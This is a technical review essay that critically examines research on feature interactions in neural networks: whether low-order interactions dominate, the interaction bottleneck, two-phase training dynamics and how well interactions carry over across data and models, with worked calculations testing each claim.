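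Ten features are also very few for an image or a text. With ten features, a list of 100 effects is ten times as long as a list of attributions, so it is not obviously easier to read. The theory gives some reason to expect the list to grow only modestly as features are added. If p stayed at 1.18, δ were negligible and nothing else changed, going from 10 to 1,000 features would multiply the limit for each order by about 230 and the number of pairs by 11,100. But nobody has shown that these quantities stay constant, and Ren and colleagues measured p only for ten words. The results for long reviews are more direct evidence that a short list remains useful at 1,000 words but no longer reproduces the outputs closely.

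A surrogate that reproduces a network's outputs perfectly may still compute them differently. In the three-feature example, the AND, OR and mixed formulas all give the same outputs with different lists of effects, and at most one of them could describe the actual steps of a computation. A simple computation can also produce hundreds of interactions, as the sine function shows. Zhang and colleagues accept that their explanation is not fully equivalent to the network's true function. Butler and colleagues warn that the interactions may not represent the model's reasoning when the trees predict the model's outputs poorly.

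One reply is that an interaction can be useful if it predicts what happens when someone changes the input or the network. *SPEX* gives a small example using a modified trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. A Llama model answered it correctly only 11.8% of the time. The method found negative effects in the last sentence, which warns that pulling the lever may cause physical strain. This was surprising because the warning is a reason to leave the lever alone, which was the correct answer. Removing the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%.

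Butler and colleagues treated the 96 attention heads in three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B as features and switched off 5,000 random combinations while the model answered 120 history questions. They fitted interactions between the heads to the results and used them to choose which heads to keep. On the remaining 111 questions, the reduced models were more accurate than those chosen with LASSO or by taking the best random combination, whether the layers were early, middle or late. The interactions therefore helped predict the effect of changes inside the network, but they do not show what the heads compute or how they pass information to each other.

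Zhang and colleagues suggest that interactions may be more fundamental than individual neurons, because different models share many interactions but not neurons with the same roles. Shared interactions are evidence that the networks respond to the same combinations of features. But two networks can produce the same outputs through different internal steps, so one would have to examine their internal activity to see whether they process those combinations in the same way.

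## Whether the strong interactions are mostly of low order

A short list of interactions can still contain large groups of features. A network that responds only when all ten of its features are present has a single interaction of order 10. If every feature and every pair has an effect instead, the ten features produce 55 interactions, none above order 2. The August 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues reproduced 99.7% of the variation in the outputs with 100 effects per input, but that figure alone does not show how many features each effect involves.

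### Three meanings of "most"

"Low orders carry most of the decision" can mean that they account for most of the absolute effect, most of the net output, or most of the variance over masked inputs. For the example v = A + 2B − 2AB + 3ABC, the three shares are:

| Highest order included | Share of absolute effect | Share of net output | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/8 (38%) | 3/4 (75%) | 71% |
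| 2 | 5/8 (63%) | 1/4 (25%) | 91% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

First-order effects are a minority by the first measure and a clear majority by the other two. Including pairs lowers the share of the net output, because −2AB cancels most of what the single features add. The low-order share of the output can therefore be high only because of the order chosen as the cutoff.

The last column is the R² of the best-fitting model with no interactions above the given order. This model has to be refitted at each order. If we instead keep the original coefficients and drop the higher-order terms, A + 2B has an R² of 0.58, and adding the correct pair term, −2AB, lowers it to 0.24 because 3ABC is not there to offset it.

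Variance also favours low orders. If each feature has an even chance of being masked, an AND of ten features is active in one in 1,024 masked inputs. A single feature with the same effect is active in half of them and produces about 256 times as much variance, although both add the same amount to the output on the original input. A model can explain nearly all the variance and still miss a large interaction that decides the prediction on the original input.

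### How much of the variance low orders explain

The clearest measurements of the variance share come from *SPEX*, by researchers independent of the Shanghai group. *SPEX* compares its own method with models that include all interactions up to a chosen order. These models are fitted with the Faith-Banzhaf index, which works like Faith-Shap but gives every masked input equal weight. With equal weights, the squared error splits into a separate part for each Fourier term, so the best model of order k keeps exactly the terms up to degree k, and its R² is the share of the variance that those terms account for.

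The table shows the R² on new random masks. The last three rows give the exact shares for a single AND:

| Input | Order 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 16–31 words | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 | |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | | |
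| AND of three features | 0.43 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AND of four features | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| AND of ten features | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

For short film reviews, single words and pairs explain at least 93% of the variance, and groups of three explain most of the rest. This strongly supports the low-order claim, at least for a sentiment classifier.

In question answering, by contrast, groups of up to four sentences leave 16% of the variance unexplained in the shortest passages, even though every HotpotQA question can be answered from at most three sentences. The fit used roughly ten or more masked inputs per estimated score, so fitting error probably accounts for little of that 16%. The language model seems to respond to larger groups of sentences than the task requires.

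The interactions that *SPEX* finds are weaker evidence that strong interactions are mostly of low order, because its search is designed for sets of about five features or fewer. Some of the strong interactions it finds still involve more than two features. For example, GPT-4o mini answered a modified trolley problem wrongly 92.1% of the time, and one of the top interactions *SPEX* found was a negative order-4 interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". The researchers suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle.

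### Why transformers might favour low degrees

Butler and colleagues cite theoretical papers by Hahn and Rofin and by Abbe and colleagues, both from 2024, as establishing that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, have Fourier expansions of low degree. Hahn and Rofin's paper concerns sensitive functions, whose output changes when almost any single input changes. Sensitivity and degree are closely linked:

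average degree = Σ (mean squared change from switching feature i) / (4 × variance), over all features i

The average degree weights the degree of each Fourier term by its squared coefficient. In the three-feature example, switching A, B and C changes the output by a mean square of 1.75, 4.25 and 2.25 over all masked inputs. These sum to 8.25. The variance is about 1.48, and four times the variance is 5.94, so the average degree is 8.25 / 5.94, or 1.39. For the parity of ten features, every switch changes the output between 1 and −1, and the average degree is 10. A network that has difficulty learning sensitive functions will therefore tend towards low degrees.

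The formula also lets us estimate the average degree with little computation, by switching single features on or off in randomly masked inputs instead of computing interactions. The estimate would show whether the variance is mostly at low degrees, even in a text of 1,000 words, which has too many pairs to list, let alone larger groups.

We can't draw conclusions about order directly from this theory, for two reasons. First, it describes how a network responds to input changes in general, while the value function covers only masked versions of one input. Second, a low degree does not imply a low order, as we saw with the AND of ten features.

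Butler and colleagues also cite work by Abbe and colleagues on the "staircase property", in which networks use simple terms as steps towards larger ones. In a function such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, learning each term makes the next easier to find. This fits the hierarchy that Butler and colleagues found among the strongest Fourier terms, nearly all of which could be built up one feature at a time through other strong terms. A stricter test, which requires every subset of a term's features to have a strong term too, gave somewhat lower rates as the list of strongest terms grew longer. Large groups therefore rarely act without smaller ones, so a model limited to low orders captures part of their effect, but the large groups may still be strong.

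### Net output and absolute effect in language models

*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026), from the Shanghai group, provides evidence on the other two measures. It covers more than a dozen open language models, including several versions of Qwen and LLaMA. For each prompt, the researchers fitted AND-OR interactions to the log-odds of the next token and added up the positive and negative effects of each order. They then compared pairs of models and called an interaction shared if both models had it with the same sign.

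Interactions shared between models were concentrated at lower orders, and most were positive. Those found in only one model involved more words and largely cancelled. Lou and colleagues measured this cancellation with the ratio of the net effect to the sum of absolute effects, which, unlike the cancellation coefficient, also counts cancellation between orders. Most of the prediction score came from the shared interactions. The higher-order, unshared ones therefore made up a larger part of the absolute effect than of the output, so low orders look more dominant when measured by their contribution to the output.

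Noise could produce part of this pattern, because the false effects it causes would tend to have high orders, mixed signs and no counterpart in the other model. Lou and colleagues think the unshared interactions behave like noise. If they are right, the absolute share overstates how much of each network's logic has a high order. Prompts also varied widely around the averages, and some had mostly unshared interactions.

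### Finding the order a classifier needs

Bordt and von Luxburg connect interaction scores with generalized additive models, which add up separate functions of single features or small groups. Their k-SII scores can be used to find the interaction order a classifier needs. One raises the order until the scores, added up for each masked input, match the classifier's outputs. In the three-feature example, R² is 0.41 for Shapley values, 0.87 at order 2 and 1 at order 3.

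The first two values are lower than the 0.71 and 0.91 of the best fit because k-SII has to match the full output exactly. A low R² at order 2 therefore does not prove that strong higher-order interactions exist. Conversely, if each output is averaged over random replacement values, a classifier may appear to need only low orders because the higher ones are too hard to measure.

### The interaction bottleneck

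The December 2025 study by Deng and colleagues, from Xi'an Jiaotong University and the Shanghai group, seems to contradict the low-order claim. They report that pair interactions are strong when very few or nearly all other features are present and weak in between, a pattern they call the interaction bottleneck.

Their measure starts from I_m(i, j), the average interaction of a pair over all contexts of m features. They drop its sign, average over pairs and inputs, and divide by the mean over all context sizes:

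J(m) = mean |I_m(i, j)| / mean over all m′ of mean |I_m′(i, j)|

If a network's pairs of features interact equally strongly at every context size, J is always 1. In the networks that Deng and colleagues tested, J was typically high when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the features were present, and substantially lower near 50%. They found this U-shape in convolutional image networks, vision transformers, 3D point-cloud networks, language transformers such as BERT, and small networks for tabular data. The U-shape also persisted throughout training.

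Their explanation concerns how strongly training acts on interactions at each context size:

1. The output is a weighted sum of the I_m, so each update of the network's parameters splits into one part for each pair and context size.
2. I_m averages over every context of m features. With n features, there are (n − 2 choose m) such contexts, and the number is largest in the middle.
3. If the gradients for different contexts point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel in the average, and the more contexts there are, the less remains.

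The resulting learning strength is

F(m) = Cσ × (n − m − 1) / [n(n − 1)] × 1 / √(n − 2 choose m)

where σ is the standard deviation of the gradients and C does not depend on m.

The formula has a weakness at large contexts. With ten features, F falls from 1 at m = 0, taken as the reference, to 0.06 at m = 5 and recovers only to 0.11 at m = 8. The factor n − m − 1, which comes from the weight of each I_m in the output, keeps the right-hand side of the U low. Deng and colleagues report a close match between theory and measurement, but they calculated F with far fewer features than the network had, on the grounds that networks learn redundant representations. The match is a weaker test of the formula because the number of features can be adjusted in this way.

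The argument also assumes that gradients average to zero, which Deng and colleagues say they checked empirically. The square root requires that the gradients for different contexts be uncorrelated as well. A pure pair effect violates this because the effect and its gradient are the same in every context, so averaging does not weaken the effect.

More importantly, the measure can produce a U-shape without any learning. Suppose a function returns an independent random number for every masked input. With no context or a full context, I_m is a single measurement. At intermediate context sizes, it averages many measurements, and the positive and negative ones partly cancel. With ten features, there are 70 contexts of size 4, so the typical |I_m| at that size is 1/√70, or about 12%, of its value at either end.

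The middle of the U may therefore contain strong interactions whose signs vary from one context to the next. This fits Deng and colleagues' statement that a pair's effect fluctuates strongly between partial contexts. One could distinguish weak interactions from strong ones that cancel by averaging |Δ| over individual contexts instead of taking the absolute value of the average. If that curve is flat, the interactions in the middle are as strong as elsewhere but cancel when averaged.

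### Why the U-shape does not contradict low-order results

"Order" here means the size of the context, so strong high-order interactions are not evidence that features act in large groups. Effects between pairs of features would produce them too. Pair effects alone can't explain the dip at middle orders, but effects among groups of three can.

Take a network with ten features in which every pair has an effect of +1 and every group of three an effect of −¼. Each pair belongs to eight groups of three, and a context of m features includes m of them, so

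I_m = 1 − m/4

This is 1 with no context, 0 with four features and −1 with all eight. After dropping the sign, the curve falls from 1 to 0 and rises back to 1, although no interaction has an order above 3. Very different networks can show much the same shape:

| Network with ten features | m = 0 | m = 4 | m = 8 | Orders of its interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of +1, groups of three of −¼ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 and 3 |
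| One OR of all features plus one AND of all features | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Independent random outputs | 1 | 0.12 | 1 | all |

The values are |I_m|, scaled to 1 at m = 0. In the second network, any two features are redundant when no other feature is present, because either one triggers the OR, but synergistic when all the others are present, because the AND requires both.

The U-shape is therefore compatible with both low-order and high-order interactions, and the bottleneck is better evidence of cancellation than of high order. The U-shape does rule out a network with only single-feature and pair effects, since its curve would be flat. The fall from the left end also requires some larger groups to have effects opposite in sign to the pair's, because effects of the same sign could only make |I_m| grow with m.

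### Networks trained towards small or large contexts

Deng and colleagues also changed the distribution through training. They built a signal that compares outputs with two different fractions of the features present, r₁ and r₂:

Δu = average of v(S₂) − (r₂/r₁) × v(S₁)

Here S₁ is a random set containing a fraction r₁ of the features, and S₂ adds features up to a fraction r₂. One additional loss trains the network to classify from Δu alone, which strengthens the interactions in that range. Another rewards uncertainty in predictions made from Δu, which weakens those interactions.

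With many features, an effect of order k is present in a fraction of about r^k of random sets of relative size r, so it enters the signal Δu with a weight of about r₂(r₂^(k−1) − r₁^(k−1)). Single-feature effects cancel exactly. For r₁ = 0.7 and r₂ = 1, the weight is 0.30 for pairs, 0.51 for groups of three and 0.96 for groups of ten. Penalizing this signal, which produces what Deng and colleagues call low-order networks, therefore discourages large groups more than small ones. For their mid-order networks, they encouraged the signal with r₁ = 0.3 and r₂ = 0.7, where the weight is about 0.28 for pairs and groups of three and only 0.03 for groups of ten.

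For the high-order networks, they penalized the range from 0 to 0.5. The formula divides by zero for this range, but they presumably wanted a network that cannot make its prediction from half of the features or fewer.

The table shows results for AlexNet, an image network, and for a five-layer network on two tabular data sets. The loss gap is the difference between test and training loss. The last two columns give accuracy after an attack that searches for small input changes that cause errors:

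| Version | Training loss, CIFAR-10 | Loss gap, CIFAR-10 | Training loss, Tiny-ImageNet | Loss gap, Tiny-ImageNet | Attacked accuracy, census | Attacked accuracy, commercial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order | 0.093 | 0.384 | 0.188 | 1.66 | 42.4% | 29.8% |
| Normal | 0.004 | 0.580 | 0.016 | 2.76 | 38.2% | 27.0% |
| Mid-order | | | | | 15.9% | 23.7% |
| High-order | 0.004 | 0.761 | 0.027 | 2.88 | 7.3% | 22.0% |

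Low-order networks fitted the training data less closely but had the smallest loss gap. They also withstood attacks 3 to 4 percentage points better than normal networks. High-order networks had the largest gap and were the easiest to attack. A second image network (VGG-16) and an eight-layer tabular network gave similar results.

Deng and colleagues' conclusion that high-order networks fit best holds for the tabular networks, where training accuracy approached 100%. Among the image networks, the high-order ones fitted no better than normal ones, and slightly worse on Tiny-ImageNet.

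The gain in generalization is also less clear than the loss gap suggests. Final test accuracies on the tabular data were close for all four versions. Confident mistakes raise the loss sharply, and the penalty used for the low-order networks favors uncertain predictions. Some of their advantage may therefore come from lower confidence rather than more correct answers. Reporting test accuracy next to test loss for the image networks would help settle this.

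Deng and colleagues also compared accuracy after masking random parts of an image with accuracy after masking only its edges. High-order networks did much better when the centre stayed intact, which the researchers take as a sign that these networks use an object's overall structure. But the training penalty had made the networks uncertain about random fragments, so it partly explains their poor accuracy under random masking.

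### Groups of three inside a single-cell model

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, worked independently of the Shanghai group and measured interactions among three features at a time. The model was Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million cells. The features are internal components of the model rather than genes, and were extracted with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into parts that are easier to interpret.

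Kendiukhov chose eight groups of three components, mostly from the same biological pathway, with one component each from an early, a middle and a later layer. He switched off every combination of components within each group in 200 cells and measured the effect on components near the model's output. He divided the effect of switching off all three by the sum of their separate effects. A ratio below 1 counted as redundancy and a ratio above 1 as synergy.

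The average ratio was 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for groups of three from the same pathway. Of 5,000 affected components, 4,703 had a combined effect below the sum and only 7 had one above it. Kendiukhov concludes that redundancy increases with order and that the model has no components that must act together.

The labels depend, though, on whether the measurement removes components or adds them. If an effect needs both A and B, switching off either one or both removes it. The ratio is 1/2, or 1/3 for an AND of three components, so the study would count these ANDs as increasing redundancy. If either A or B is enough, switching off one changes nothing and switching off both removes the effect, which the study would count as synergy. Adding features to a masked input gives the opposite label in both cases.

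The averages can be converted for illustration. Suppose the three components have equal separate effects of 1 in the same direction, and treat the study's standardized effect sizes as ordinary outputs. Switching off two then has an effect of 1.48 and switching off three an effect of 1.77. Starting with all three off and switching them back on gives:

| Order | Size of each effect | Total | Share |
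|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 49% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 32% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 19% |

All of these effects are positive. On these assumptions, half of the total comes from interactions, and the components work together instead of duplicating one another. Real effects can have opposite signs, and the ratio then falls below 1 even without any interaction. If switching off A raises a component by 1 and switching off B lowers it by 1, the combined effect is zero, and the study would count this as complete redundancy.

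The results are weak evidence about the order of interactions among input features. Switching off an early component can change later ones that depend on it, whereas masking one gene or word leaves the other inputs unchanged. Eight groups chosen for their related functions are also a small and unusual sample. To get a result to compare with those for words and image blocks, one could apply the same procedure to the genes themselves, choosing groups at random and reporting signed effects for each order.

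## Which orders appear during training and carry over to new data

A network's interactions change as it trains, so the orders found depend on when one measures them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning*, reported a regular sequence in which low orders come first and higher orders follow as the network begins to overfit, that is, to fit details of the training data that do not recur in new data. If this is right, an interaction's order helps indicate whether it will carry over to new data.

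Most of this evidence again comes from the Shanghai group. The group later repeated the result on other networks, but those tests are not independent replications.

### The two phases

The 2024 report covers LeNet, AlexNet and several VGG networks for images, two small BERT models for film reviews, and a network for 3D point clouds. The researchers picked ten features of each input, computed the AND-OR interactions at several points in training, and added up the strong positive and negative effects of each order. They found the same sequence in all of these networks:

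- *Before training*, most of the effect lies at middle orders.
- *In the first phase*, middle and high orders shrink and low orders grow, until the network has almost only low-order interactions.
- *In the second phase*, interactions of gradually rising order appear.

Before training, a random network appears to encode middle-order interactions simply because most sets of features are of middle size. If every set has a random effect of the same typical size, the total for each order is proportional to the number of sets of that order, and ten features have 10 sets of one but 252 sets of five. If the outputs are random instead, the peak is at order 6, as in the earlier example with 1% noise.

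During the second phase, the gap between test loss and training loss widens, which is the usual sign of overfitting. This is partly true by definition, because the researchers set the boundary between the phases at the epoch (pass through the training data) when the gap began to widen. The informative finding is that, just before that epoch, most of the networks had only interactions of the lowest orders.

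The group found the two phases again in an August 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, which followed a VGG-16 network through 256 epochs on Tiny-ImageNet and measured interactions on 200 pictures, one from each category. In a related test, first- and second-order effects dominated after 8 epochs.

These charts show relative strengths. Both the August 2026 study and *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* divide the strength at each order by the average over all orders, because outputs grow enormously during training. If the low-order effects grow from 1 to 100 while the middle-order effects stay at 10, the middle orders' share falls from 91% to 9%, even though their effects haven't changed. The threshold for a strong interaction also rises with the outputs, so unchanged effects can drop out of the chart. Plotting the unscaled totals as well would show how much the first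 phase actually removes.

According to the 2024 report, test accuracy keeps rising during the second phase, when networks learn both useful and overfitted interactions.

### Why low orders might come first

*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* offers a mathematical account of the sequence. It treats the interactions of the finished network as a target and asks which interactions best approximate that target when noise disturbs the network's parameters. The argument has three steps:

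1. Write the output for each masked input as a sum of effects, each multiplied by a trigger that is 1 when all its features are present and 0 otherwise.
2. Add independent noise to every trigger. Its variance is 2^k × σ² for an effect of order k, in line with the growth of noise with order described earlier.
3. Find the effects w(T) that minimize the expected squared error over all masked inputs.

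Averaging over the noise turns it into a penalty, so the quantity to minimize is

mean squared error + σ² × Σ 2^|T| × w(T)²

Each additional feature doubles the penalty on an effect of a given size. The paper assumes that σ² is large early in training and shrinks towards zero, at which point the solution equals the finished network's interactions.

A simple case shows how this delays high orders. Suppose the target has a single effect of size 1 and order k, and the fit contains only that effect. An AND of k features is active in a fraction 2^−k of the masked inputs, so the best value is 1 / (1 + 4^k × σ²):

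| Order | σ² = 1 | σ² = 0.01 | σ² = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.71 |

As the noise falls, the effects of single features reach their full size first, then pairwise effects, and six-way effects last. In a fit with many effects, low-order terms can also substitute for high-order ones, so the exact numbers would differ.

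The researchers compared the predicted distributions with measured ones for AlexNet, VGG, BERT and a point-cloud network, and reported a close match throughout the second phase. But they took the target from the finished network and chose the σ² that fit best at each epoch. So the theory predicts the path between two known points, but not when a network moves along it or where it ends. A stronger test would derive σ² from something measurable, such as how much the parameters still change from one epoch to the next.

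The account also gives every masked input equal weight, whereas real training mostly uses whole images and sentences. This weighting affects the size of the delay. In the table, 0.02 of the six-way effect survives at σ² = 0.01, but 0.61 would survive if only the unmasked input counted. The preference for low orders remains, but much of its strength comes from inputs the network does not see in training.

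For the first phase, the account says only that training moves the random initial interactions towards the best solution under heavy noise.

### Confusing samples

Averages over many inputs hide which inputs gain new interactions. In their 2025 study of low-layer parameters, Zhang and colleagues found that the offsetting high-order interactions that emerge during overfitting appear on only some inputs, which they call confusing samples. On the other inputs, the distribution of interactions barely changes.

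Confusing samples only partly overlap with hard samples, the ones with the highest loss. Most hard samples have many opposing effects that cancel and leave the prediction uncertain. Others are hard because the network has learned few interactions of any kind for them. Some confusing samples are not hard, because they have enough uncancelled low-order effects for a confident prediction, even though many opposing high-order effects also contribute to it.

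To find out why networks with similar accuracy usually have different confusing samples, the researchers copied parts of other trained networks into pairs of new ones, then compared the average order of each test input's interactions between the two networks in a pair:

| Low layers | Other difference between the two networks | Confusing samples |
|---|---|---|
| different | none | largely different |
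| the same | training data | more alike |
| the same | starting values of the high layers | similar |
| the same | architecture above the low layers | similar |

For ResNet-56, an image network, the low layers were the first nine convolutional layers, and the two training sets had 1,000 pictures each. Sharing only the first layer was enough to make the confusing samples similar. The researchers conclude that the random starting values of the low layers largely determine which inputs become confusing. Similar tests with a small BERT model supported this, though they did not vary the model's architecture.

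The similarity might also come from masking. If training leaves the shared layers unchanged, both networks pass the same features to their upper layers for every masked input. When masking a picture produces unusual features, both networks may show high-order effects on it, whatever they have learned. Repeating the comparison with a different baseline value would test this. If the same pictures stayed confusing, masking would be an unlikely cause.

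In either case, the inputs with the most complicated explanations are not necessarily the most complicated inputs. If a picture's explanation contains many opposing high-order effects, checking a second network can help show whether the picture requires them.

### Decay-shaped and spindle-shaped distributions

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, propose that a network's interactions are a mixture of two distributions. The interactions that carry over to new data have a *decay-shaped* distribution, in which total strength is greatest at low orders and falls as the order rises. Those that do not carry over have a *spindle-shaped* distribution, with most of their strength at middle orders and little at low or high orders.

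The spindle shape comes from counting sets of features, as in a random network. Its strength at order m is proportional to the number of ways to choose m features from αn, where n is the number of features and α adjusts for those that don't interact. With ten features, the peak is at order 5 when α = 1 and at order 3 when α = 0.6. The formula gives positive and negative effects equal strength, so they cancel completely at every order. For the decay-shaped part, the researchers use the noise-penalty formula from the previous theory.

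They then fit the sum of the two shapes to the measured totals by adjusting four numbers: the size of each shape, α for the spindle and the noise level for the decay. The fit was close in several image networks and a BERT model. During normal learning, the decay grew and the spindle shrank, but the spindle returned during overfitting.

In two further experiments, Cheng and colleagues disturbed a trained network, adding random noise to its parameters in one and making small input changes designed to mislead it in the other. The new effects were spindle-shaped in both experiments, and stronger disturbances enlarged the spindle but left the decay-shaped part almost unchanged.

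The parameter experiment only weakly supports the proposal. Random changes spread over all sets would produce a spindle in any network, so the experiment doesn't show that every interaction that fails on new data looks like noise. The change during overfitting is better evidence because nobody added noise there. But the method labels effects by the shape they fit, without checking each one on new data. If a task depended on many different groups of five features, the fit could assign their effects to the spindle.

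Cheng and colleagues describe a general trend and say they cannot guarantee that any particular interaction in the decay-shaped part will carry over to new data, or that any particular interaction in the spindle-shaped part will not.

### Comparing training data with new data

A more direct approach compares the interactions found in training inputs with those found in test inputs. For each category, the 2024 report averages the effect of every set of features over the training inputs and again over the test inputs. It splits each average into a positive and a negative part and calculates the Jaccard similarity for each order:

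similarity = (sum of the smaller values) / (sum of the larger values)

Similarity between two lists ranges from 0, when they have no effects in common, to 1, when they are identical. It fell as interaction order rose in LeNet and VGG networks on four image sets. The 2025 study of low-layer parameters found the same pattern in other image networks and a BERT model.

As a reference value, two lists of random noise with the same spread would score about 0.17, since half of the entries have the same sign by chance. Averages over few inputs also contain more leftover noise at high orders, which lowers the score even if the underlying effects are equal. Comparing two halves of the training inputs in the same way would show how much of the fall in the score comes from this noise.

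The August 2026 study instead compares the two VGG-16 networks mentioned earlier, each trained on a different half of the Tiny-ImageNet training set. An interaction counts as carrying over if it involves exactly the same features in both networks, exceeds the threshold in both and has the same sign. By this measure, more than 70% of the first-order effect carried over, but only 32.75% of the sixth-order effect.

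The overall share is higher for positive effects than for negative ones (42.7% against 31.6%), plausibly because training on either half raises the log-odds of the correct class, and only positive effects contribute to that increase in both networks.

If the two networks also began with different random parameters, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data. The study of confusing samples found that different low layers are enough to move high-order effects to other inputs, even with identical training data. Some of the 67% of the sixth-order effect that the networks did not share may therefore come from the random start. Training two networks on the *same* half from different random parameters would provide a control. If they also shared only a third of the sixth-order effect, the low figure would be little evidence about how well such effects carry over to new data.

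### What requiring the same set does to high orders

Ten features form 10 sets of one and 210 sets of six, so two networks are much more likely to share an interaction by chance at order 1 than at order 6. Suppose each network has five strong AND interactions at each of these orders, with random features and signs. An interaction in one network would then match the features and sign of one in the other 25% of the time at order 1 and 1.2% of the time at order 6.

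Subtracting chance matches and rescaling so that perfect agreement is still 100% reduces 70% to 60% and 32.75% to 32%. The gap between the orders becomes smaller but remains. Dividing by the chance rate instead makes the sixth-order result more striking, at 27 times chance compared with 2.8 times for the other order. Both comparisons depend on the assumed number of strong interactions, which the study could report for each order.

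A second problem is that the measure gives no credit for near misses. If one network responds to six blocks of a dog's head and the other to five of the same six, the measure counts no match, although the two respond alike to most masked versions of the picture. As a rough comparison, if each feature in a group of six independently had a 70% chance of reappearing in the other network's group, all six would reappear only about 12% of the time (0.7^6 ≈ 0.12), well below the measured 32.75%. The individual features in high-order groups could therefore be at least as reproducible as single features, even though the match rate falls from 70% to 33%.

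The threshold adds to the penalty because an effect just above it in one network and just below it in the other counts as unshared. This affects weak interactions most, and interactions are weaker on average when the same total is spread over 210 sets rather than 10.

A fairer test would add up all effects of one order for each masked input and correlate these sums between the two networks, so that near misses and effects close to the threshold count in part. The measured shares support the rule that a specific high-order interaction is less likely to reappear in another network than a specific single-feature effect, but they do not establish that the network's high-order behaviour as a whole fails to carry over.

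### Sharing across inputs

The August 2026 study also tests whether different inputs to one network share interactions. For a ResNet-50 that recognizes eyeglasses, the researchers marked nine parts, such as the nose, mouth and hair, in each of 50 face pictures. For a point-cloud network, they used nine parts of each of 100 motorbikes. They then listed the 100 strong interactions that occurred most often across the inputs. On average, this list included 83.0% of the strong interactions in a face picture and 68.7% of those in a motorbike.

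Nine features form 511 non-empty sets, which gives 1,022 possible interactions when AND and OR are counted separately. Only 90 of these involve one or two features, so a list of 100 could include them all. Coverage could therefore be high because most strong interactions are of low order, even if the network doesn't apply the same specific combinations to different faces. Reporting coverage separately for orders 3 and above would distinguish these two explanations.

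The researchers also built the list from the same inputs they tested it on, according to their description. With 50 faces, an interaction that occurs in only a few can still make the list. Building the list from half of the faces and testing it on the rest would remove the advantage of reusing the same inputs.

### Sharing across language models

The August 2026 study compared two pairs of language models: Qwen2.5-7B with a DeepSeek-R1 model distilled into Llama, and Phi-4 with a DeepSeek-R1 model distilled into Qwen. First- and second-order interactions were shared most often. The researchers draw no strong conclusions about orders 8 to 10, where strong interactions were extremely rare.

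The June 2026 comparison by Lou and colleagues covers more models. As described earlier, the shared interactions were of lower order and cancelled less than the unshared ones. They were also strong and few, averaging 2 to 22 per prediction depending on the model, compared with 58 to 78 unshared ones.

To compare two models, Lou and colleagues add up the shared effects and the unshared effects separately, drop the signs of the two totals, and calculate

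κ = shared total / (shared total + unshared total)

For more advanced models, such as Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3-8B, κ was between 61% and 77%, even across model families. It was lower for older or weaker models such as BERT-large and Falcon-7B.

Unshared effects that cancel each other do not count in this measure. Suppose the shared effects add up to +3, while the unshared ones include +10 and −9. The unshared total is then 1 and κ is 75%, although shared effects make up only 3 of the 22 units of absolute effect, or 14%. A high κ therefore shows that the two models reach their scores through shared interactions in net terms, but most of what either model responds to may still be unshared.

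The choice of predictions also makes agreement more likely, because for each prompt the researchers explained a next word that both models ranked highly. The models' training texts probably overlap too, so shared interactions are less surprising than they would be for networks trained on separate data. Lou and colleagues note that they tested single next-word predictions, not long answers, and didn't test any large closed models.

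### Does a rising order cause overfitting?

High-order effects and the loss gap grow at the same time, but one need not cause the other. As a network becomes more confident, its outputs grow, which can widen the loss gap and push more interactions over a threshold. Alternatively, the network may learn the easiest training examples first, and the remaining ones may happen to need more features and be less typical of new data.

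In an experiment in the 2024 report, the researchers gave a small share of the training pictures wrong labels, which a network can learn only by memorizing. The networks relied on interactions of much higher order for these pictures than for correctly labelled ones. This makes sense because a network that mislabels one picture of a 7 but not the others has to respond to a combination of features that only that picture has.

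The result is good evidence that memorizing produces high-order interactions, but it does not establish that a high-order interaction indicates memorizing. A question whose answer depends on three separate sentences also requires a combination of features, and a network that ignored that combination would do worse on new questions.

Changing the interaction orders directly is the better test of cause. Deng and colleagues used an additional loss to train low-order networks, which had a smaller loss gap, though lower confidence may explain part of the reduction.

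Dropout, a more common intervention with a related effect, switches off randomly chosen inputs or internal units at each training step. If it keeps each feature with probability p, it keeps all k features in an interaction with probability p^k. For p = 0.8, this probability is 80% at order 1, 33% at order 5 and 11% at order 10. *Möbius Interaction Filtering* (Qin and Wang, 2026) uses the same formula to combine predictions rather than for dropout.

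In practice, dropout usually divides the surviving values by p to keep their average unchanged. For an effect that multiplies k features with baseline values of zero, this scaling preserves the effect's average but adds a variance of (p^−k − 1) times the squared effect. With p = ½, the factor is 2^k − 1, which grows with k at almost the same rate as the noise penalty above. Randomly removing inputs therefore discourages high orders, much as the Shanghai theory assumes parameter noise does.

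The calculation does not apply to dropout inside a network. A single internal unit may respond to a combination of six features, and dropout then removes the whole interaction as often as it would remove a single-feature effect. Better generalization with dropout is therefore consistent with the claim about order but cannot confirm it. A test would require training the same network at several dropout rates and measuring both the orders and the test accuracy, and even then the other effects of dropout could explain a change in accuracy.

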